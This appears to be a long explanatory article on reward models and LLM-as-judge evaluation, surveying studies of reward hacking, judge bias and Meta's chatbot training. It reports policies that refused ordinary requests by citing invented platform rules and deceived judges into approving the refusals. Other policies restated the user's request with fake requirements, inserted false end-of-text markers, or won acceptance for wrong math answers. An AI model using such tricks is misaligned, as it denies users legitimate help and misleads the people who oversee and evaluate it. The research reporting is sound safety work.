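People also disagree with each other. In the data for NVIDIA's reward model, three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then removed outlying ratings and the pairs that split the annotators, and kappa rose to 0.878. NVIDIA later did the same for the gold judge in the 2026 scaling experiment. A judge tested only on pairs left after this filtering will look more accurate than it would on everyday prompts, many of which divide people.

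Combining several people's ratings into one label can also make an AI judge look better than it is. The combined label is less noisy than any one person's rating, so it is easier for a judge to agree with that label than for one person to agree with another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often seemed to match or beat human raters for this reason, but that people did better overall on all three benchmarks when the two were compared on equal terms.

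Order and style affect people too. NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Li and colleagues, describing style control on Arena, say length is the most influential style feature, ahead of formatting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway both people and LLM judges.

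Developers can also optimize for the voters. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score from an experimental chat version that differed from the released model. The released version ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version for human preference, and Arena tightened its rules. Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities objected that Arena let some large companies test many private versions and publish only the best result. Arena disputed their account, saying that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find out which version people preferred.

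Choosing the best of several private versions raises the score partly through luck. Suppose a developer enters 20 equally good versions, each with a 95% confidence interval of ten points either way. The best will score about ten points above their average by chance alone. New votes after the release would remove this advantage, but not any gain from a real fit to Arena voters' tastes. A developer who selects models by these votes is using them as a proxy reward.

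### Testing a judge's gain with people

An AI judge that usually agrees with people can still report a gain that doesn't exist. If a judge agrees with people on 68% of pairs and all its errors favor the new policy, it will report a win rate of 82% for a policy that people prefer only half the time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the agreement rate alone can't rule this out. Developers need human labels to check which policy the judge's errors favor.

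The comparison should be blind, with the answers in random order. Its prompts should come from the intended users and should not have appeared in training or in the benchmark. One vote on each of 400 prompts usually gives a better estimate of the win rate than four votes on each of 100, but measuring how often people agree requires a smaller set of prompts with several raters each. With 400 votes, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% would take several thousand votes.

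Testing several checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, can reveal overoptimization that a single test would miss. Suppose that over three checkpoints, the win rate against the starting model rises from 60% to 70% to 80% according to the AI judge, but goes from 54% to 60% to 51% according to people. Testing only the last checkpoint with people would suggest that training had achieved almost nothing, even though they preferred the second checkpoint to the starting model 60% of the time. A developer who chooses the second checkpoint should then test it on new prompts, because the highest of several measured win rates is partly due to luck.

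It also helps to report agreement after correcting for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the answers it checks are good. Google recommends this correction, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). It also recommends repeating each judgment to test consistency and comparing at least two judges, though the judges can share errors.

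### Combining human and judge labels

A developer with a few hundred human labels and thousands of judge labels can combine them. Suppose the judge prefers the new policy on 62% of 10,000 pairs. People label another 400 pairs and prefer it on 53%, while the judge prefers it on 61% of the same 400. The judge's rate is eight points too high on those 400 pairs, so the simplest corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

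This removes the judge's average bias, but with a weak judge it adds so much noise that the result is less precise than the 400 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a better estimate, which gives the judge a weight λ:

win rate = human average + λ × (judge average on the 10,000 − judge average on the 400)

The term in brackets shows whether the 400 pairs were unusually hard or easy for the new policy. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight here is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 53.4%.

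How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its choices and people's. With n human labels and N judge labels on other pairs, the estimate is as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

human labels alone. If people and the judge each prefer the new policy about half the time, ρ is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time has a ρ of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and ρ² is 0.13. With 10,000 judge labels, 400 human labels are then worth about 457. An unlimited number of judge labels would raise this only to 460.

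| Judge's agreement with people | Value of 400 human labels with unlimited judge labels |
|---|---|
| 68% | 460 |
| 75% | 533 |
| 80% | 625 |
| 85% | 784 |
| 90% | 1,111 |

The late-2026 judges in *DSArena* would be near the top of this table if their votes were evenly balanced. With thousands of their labels, a developer would need about 50 fewer human labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen pairs and yes-or-no labels, unless it also uses information about the prompts. They also prove that, for strong policies, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the policy wins. Judge labels then at most double the value of the human labels. This limit doesn't apply to the example above, where the policy wins about half the time and the judge agrees with people more often than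 that. It would apply if people preferred the policy 75% of the time and the judge agreed with them 68% of the time.

The limit comes from wins that the judge marks as losses. Suppose people prefer a policy's answer in 90 of 100 comparisons, and a judge correctly identifies all ten losses but also marks ten wins as losses. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but half the losses it reports are false. Here ρ² is 0.44, so using the judge makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without it. If the policy loses less often and the judge still marks one win as a loss for every real loss, ρ² gets closer to one half but never reaches it.

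A judge can also agree with people often and still be uninformative. If people and the judge each prefer the new policy on 90% of pairs, but their choices are independent, they still agree 82% of the time. The judge's win rate matches the human one, but the developer can't know this without human labels, and the judge's choices add no information to those labels.

In tests with real models, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, its labels came close to doubling the value of expert labels in some cases but never did. On multiple-choice questions, the value more than doubled mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than writing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge.

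Developers also have to measure the correction again for each policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for all the models in a comparison. Preference training makes this more likely, because a policy that learns to exploit the judge changes how often the judge is wrong. If a developer measures an eight-point bias on an early checkpoint and subtracts it from a later checkpoint's score, any bias training has added since will still look like a gain.

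## Models trained against reasoning judges

Some LLM judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and these usually do better on fixed tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they also train better policies. By the gold judge's scores, policies trained against most of the reasoning judges kept improving, while those trained against verdict-only judges improved and then collapsed. But when the researchers read the answers of one high-scoring policy, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and deceiving the judges into approving the refusals.

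### Judges with and without reasoning

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It gave each answer a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, so the same models could become reasoning or non-reasoning judges.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

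1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge whose score was three points off earned 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, and cut the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to below 1%.

The judges then supplied the only reward for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

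### Gold scores during training

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run ended the same way.

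With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but this time their gold scores kept rising too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had discovered a new strategy. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to produce this sustained rise, and its policies reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with the non-reasoning version, then got worse.

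### What one policy had learned

Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently declined the request and claimed that it broke an invented platform rule. It then added text that praised the refusal and seemed to come from outside the answer. In the published example, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refuses, and the gold judge treats the invented rule as real and gives the refusal a 9.

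The gold judge already had instructions to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

This changes what the rising gold scores mean. A non-reasoning judge makes errors that the gold judge doesn't share, so a policy that exploits them loses points with the gold judge. The reasoning judges had imitated the gold judge's reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited those weaknesses would score well with both. That would explain why proxy reward and gold score didn't diverge, as they normally do when a policy is reward hacking. In support of this explanation, reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's written reasoning, led to ordinary reward hacking and falling gold scores.

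The authors inspected about 100 outputs, and this is the study's only human evidence. No raters compared the trained policies with the starting models, and no users voted on them. We can safely assume without a vote that people who ask for an essay don't want a refusal. But the inspection doesn't show whether people would have preferred the versions from the first several hundred steps, when gold scores were rising slowly and the policy may still have been answering the questions.

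### An 8-billion-parameter model level with o3

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-v2, even though this newer version of the benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4.1, and compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

The researchers trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy generated eight answers for each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven it beat. These comparisons made training take about six times as long. The table shows both policies' scores with style control, next to those of leading models from 2025.

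| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B policy, scoring reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The policy trained with the pairwise judge instead learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, which made the competing answer seem to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The policy also inserted false signs that the text had ended and repeatedly praised its answer.

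Without style control, this 8-billion-parameter policy won 99.2% of creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts, well ahead of o3. Its advantage shrank with style control, but it still nearly matched o3, because style control corrects for length and formatting but not for false claims about what the user asked for.

### Agreement on a fixed test

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Some judges used *rubrics*, lists of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. Others learned to write different amounts of reasoning, with about 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

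| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
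| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three of the judges scored about 86 on the fixed test, but the policies trained against them had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement had rubrics and still led to reward hacking. The test used answers that other models had written before training began, so it couldn't measure how a judge would respond to the new answers a policy produces during training.

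### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policies trained against non-reasoning judges were usually better than those trained against reasoning judges. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chose between two stories without reasoning. It was trained on pairs of Reddit stories with different numbers of votes, and it picked the more popular story in 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its choices to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

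The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against the non-reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold score. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the peak was 961 Elo points with the non-reasoning judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained against the reasoning judge then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the policy's best version to its last about 85% of the time.

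The two studies are more compatible than they look. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study were trained by reinforcement learning alone, a method that also failed in the Meta and Yale experiment. In both studies, the most successful judges were of the same type as the gold judge, which used reasoning in one study but not in the other. A policy's gold score may therefore partly reflect how closely its training judge matched the gold judge, including the gold judge's mistakes. Raychev and colleagues don't claim that their ranking reflects human judgments of quality.

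### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

In mathematics, researchers can check the answers, so they don't need a gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and gave a one-word verdict on whether the solution was right. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, four of which are below.

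| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points during training. The accepted mistakes were usually fluent. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

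To check whether the judges' rewards caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the cause for that policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much with any reward in such a short run.

Wang's accuracy figures use the policy's most probable answer. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose early in training, by 13 and 23 points in two combinations with the 3-billion-parameter judge, because the samples became more like the answer that was already most probable. A developer who watched only the training samples could mistake this for the policy learning to solve more problems.

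Policies tended to fool better judges less. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by how often it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Wang measured how badly a policy fooled the judge by taking the wrong answers the judge would originally have rejected and finding the share it later accepted. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between the two measures was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A judge's size alone was a poor guide to how badly it would be fooled. With the smaller policy, the share was 37% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

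A fixed test was informative for Wang's judges, which had no special training and varied widely in quality, but not in the Meta and Yale experiment, where most of the fine-tuned judges had nearly equal scores. *RewardBench 2* showed a similar pattern for reward models.

### Predicting the first error a policy exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, propose a test for specific flaws before training. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. In their GRPO runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step, so they calculated

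exposure = 256 × share of answers using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a policy uses one trick in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts half of those answers. The trick earns about 5.1 rewards per step. If the policy uses another trick in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, it earns only 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common trick first, even though the judge is worse at catching the rarer one.

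The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems in 36 main runs with seven judges, which compared its answers with the correct ones. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the first trick in six of those runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems. GRPO gives an accepted trick a larger advantage when most other answers to the same prompt fail. On hard problems, where vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers, this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

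Blocking one trick did little to protect the judge. In two runs, the researchers blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same trick as in the original run. In two others, they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

The method covers only tricks that researchers already know about. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 of them in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the original policy had used them in just 19 of 174,760 answers. In control runs without planted tricks, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Their test would have included the Llama policy's invented rules only if someone had already thought of them.

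Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted known biases in the judge. They could then see when reward hacking began and test an AI agent that searches training logs for that point.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks an overall judgment into smaller ones that are easier to check, such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's side effects. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The reward can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important.

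In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grades. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

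However, using a better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with the starting model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts, rating the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

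About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore score higher by adding facts and disclaimers, even if some were wrong. The judges on the panel agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other, but no human evaluation compared the trained policy with the starting model.

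Several projects try to improve the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the policy can't optimize for a fixed list. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how the two differ.

In a test at Alibaba, replacing an ordinary reward model with this system raised a policy's average on five public benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, and the EQ-Bench score fell by a point. The researchers used human preferences to refine the general instructions for writing rubrics, but the benchmarks don't measure whether people preferred the trained policy's answers.

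### Penalties, panels and critics

A KL penalty can work in simpler settings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an unrestrained policy learned to use stray brackets and HTML tags to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge of GSM8K answers. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from regions where small changes to the policy sharply alter the reward, gave better final performance. The penalty may have failed in the Meta and Yale experiment because training was longer or the prompts were open-ended, but no study has tested this directly.

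Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on GSM8K by averaging the verdicts of four models from different families, including the policy itself. The reward became smoother, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding judges was not enough, because the policy could still find answers that raised the average.

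Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) gave the judge a critic. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned both to solve the problems and to criticize its own solutions. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favored a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

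Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined without the critic, but reached 74.7% and stayed near that level with it. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, since developers usually can't measure true accuracy on open-ended tasks, so they don't know when to stop training. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length.

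### Retraining the judge on the policy's answers

Ye and Benton trained a better policy when they kept updating their short-story grader with critiques from a stronger model. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used a collection of good answers instead of critiques.

Their judge learns to distinguish these reference answers from the policy's latest answers, and the policy's reward for each answer is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is a reference. If the policy earns a higher reward by copying the references' length and format, those features no longer separate the two groups, so the judge has to learn deeper differences.

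Bou and colleagues trained policies against a reasoning judge on multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task. This matched training on correct answers when the judge was capable enough and training ran long enough. On the coding puzzle, the policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better after 4,000 steps than training with the true reward, but it had trained for longer than the policies it was compared with. The judge never saw correctness labels for the policy's answers.

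The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a judge is retrained alongside the policy, the two can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Bou and colleagues therefore have some of the best evidence for any of these remedies, because people examined the policy's output. They trained a policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. Human scientists found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts by leading language models. This shows that the policy had learned more than how to fool its own judge, but the scientists didn't assess the quality of the proposed research.

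## Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, are a rare case in which a developer published reward-model scores, human comparisons and user behaviour for the same project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters, which Meta released between March 2024 and March 2025. For the first seven, which came before the public launch in July 2024, reward models predicted a much larger improvement than human raters saw. After the launch, higher reward-model scores mostly went with more use of the chatbots, but version 12 had the highest score and brought no gain in use.

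### One cycle of training

Each cycle starts with conversations from the model already in use. Meta removes those that fail its privacy and safety checks, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. For example, no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, so the most popular ones don't dominate.

Annotators read these conversations, or have their own chats with the characters, and pick the more engaging of two answers. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta filters out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model could learn to score answers by those features alone.

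Meta trains two 70-billion-parameter reward models on its growing collection of comparisons. One scores each answer separately, and the other compares two answers. Meta uses the scoring model to pick the best of several answers to recent user prompts, then fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on the selected answers. A small round of DPO fixes urgent problems with safety and style. Meta then runs online reinforcement learning against the scoring model, which trains the policy only on the next reply in a stored conversation rather than on whole conversations.

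Before release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, measures faults such as false refusals, and uses the reward models to compare the new version with the previous one. It then runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and another 10% on the current one.

Meta's test has two main measures. *Engagement breadth* is the share of days on which each user engaged with the chatbots, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is each user's total activity over the week, apparently the number of messages sent, averaged over only the users who engaged at all. Results are percentage changes from the control group. If control users chat on 20% of days, a 5% gain in breadth means test users chat on 21%.

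Depth is harder to interpret because a new model can change who counts towards it. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 use the chatbot and send 20 messages each. A new model attracts five more people, who send two messages each, while the original ten carry on as before. Depth falls from 20 to 14 messages per user even though nobody chats less.

### Reward models and people before the launch

For the human comparisons, annotators chatted with a character and at every turn saw one reply from the old version and one from the new. The conversation continued with one of the two replies, chosen at random, so neither version alone determined its direction. Annotators also compared each version with GPT-4o. The table shows the win rates.

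| Version | Against previous version, reward model | Against previous version, people | Against GPT-4o, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 50.2% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 56.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 46.2% |

The differences add up over several versions. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the reward model's figures imply that version 7 would beat version 2 about 80% of the time, while people's figures imply 56%. The comparisons with GPT-4o give a similar human estimate, 58%. People therefore saw progress, but much less than the reward model's figures imply.

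People's choices between two engaging replies are very noisy, which can explain this gap without reward hacking. In a later test by Nie and colleagues, trained reward models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, but matched 71% to 73% of choices on which three annotators agreed. If a reward model scores the new version higher on 57% of prompts, and people choose the higher-scored reply 60% of the time whichever version wrote it, then people choose the new version on 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 51.4% of prompts, about what Meta measured.

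Meta also ran small A/B tests on versions 2, 3 and 4. Breadth rose by 0.4% to 0.8% and depth by 2.1% to 3.2%, though three of the six confidence intervals included zero.

### Eight releases to the public

The table compares the scoring model's win rates with the A/B results for each release after the launch. User prompts come from conversations with the public, and internal prompts come from conversations with Meta's staff and contractors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

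| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
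| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both measures, but their figures show a slight fall in breadth for version 8. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved both.

Some of the gains didn't come from preference training. Version 9's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth over a text-only model, came from its ability to draw pictures on request. Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its gain.

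Across the eight versions, the win rate on user prompts correlates at 0.50 with the change in breadth, or 0.85 without version 12. For depth, the correlations are 0.11 and 0.55. With so few versions these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the reward model was a useful guide to users' behaviour except when its score was highest.

Meta stopped the side-by-side human comparisons once it had data from the public. The published results therefore can't show whether people thought the answers improved after version 7, or whether raters would have noticed a problem with version 12.

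### Version 12

Version 12 came out in November 2024. On user prompts, the scoring model rated it above version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons. The other reward model, which evaluates two answers together and wasn't used in the reinforcement learning, put its win rate at 66.8%, so checking with a second model trained on the same comparisons didn't reveal the problem. On internal prompts, version 11 did better under the scoring model.

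The A/B test rules out all but a very small gain in breadth. The fall in depth is less certain because its interval only just excludes zero, and one such result among 16 could easily be chance. Version 12 clearly did not produce the improvement its score predicted, but it may not have made users chat less.

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the user prompts and moved towards answers the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They also blame too many emojis, but their figures show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's answers, compared with 20.2% for version 10. Another possible cause is that Meta had changed the reward. The paper cites "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason not to use predicted user reactions directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that Meta may have trained version 12 that way.

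### The 65% ceiling

After this failure, Meta decided that a new version's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began treating a large difference between user and internal prompts as a warning.

The results give little support for a limit of 65%. Three versions exceeded it on user prompts, and two of them, versions 11 and 14, had the largest gains in breadth of all eight. Meta had adopted the limit before version 14, and Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 scored 68.1%. A limit of 70% would fit the data better, although one failure can't establish that limit either. The scores also come from reward models that Meta kept retraining, so 65% may not mean the same thing from one version to the next.

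OpenAI's human ratings of summaries from overtrained models are much better evidence of the danger, but they don't show where the limit is for a different reward model and product.

The difference between the two sets of prompts separates version 12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under six for the rest. But this pattern is based on a single failure and was found afterwards. A cautious developer could use either warning to decide when to pay for a human comparison, rather than to reject the model outright.

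### Recent prompts and aging reward models

Meta also used A/B tests to compare training methods. In one, it trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. Both copies wrote fresh answers during training, so the difference came from the prompts. In another test, GRPO increased breadth by 1.52% compared with online DPO. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all the sampled answers instead of just a pair. They give no margins of error for either test, but in the release tests the margin for breadth was usually between half a point and just over one point.

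Old reward models also became less useful, so a product that keeps changing needs new labels as well as new answers. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 50% to 51% of annotators' choices in live chats from the next three batches, no better than guessing, and 56% to 58% in stored conversations. Reward models trained on the newest batch predicted 63% to 67% of that batch's live-chat choices.

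To find difficult prompts, Meta first looked for those whose answers had low average scores, but the reward model gave longer conversations lower scores regardless of quality. As a result, role-play and romantic chats were four times as common in the selection as they should have been. Meta then switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance also predicts that a policy learns faster from such prompts.

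A policy can learn unwanted behavior even when the reward is unbiased. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training prompts as well as checking the reward.

### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding thumbs-up

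Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether someone would continue the chat within ten minutes or press thumbs up. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with the preference reward model and rose from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently did not indicate a problem with version 12.

Nie and colleagues found several reasons not to use the predictions as direct rewards. Users often press thumbs up on a final answer but rarely on a clarifying question, so training on their reactions favors long answers over useful questions. People also tend to react as they say goodbye, when the chatbot is thanking or flattering them. OpenAI had similar trouble with thumbs-up data in 2025. Reaction rates also vary between kinds of chat, so the model can predict a thumbs up by recognizing a romantic role-play, regardless of the reply's quality. Meta therefore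 used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning.

### Training on "love" reactions

Another team at Meta did use a reaction as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share to one in ten in their million training examples.

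They first tested the predictions on ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. This is a very close match between a reward model and users' behaviour, but it covers only ordinary answers and one narrow kind of behaviour.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also used a reward for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

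| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

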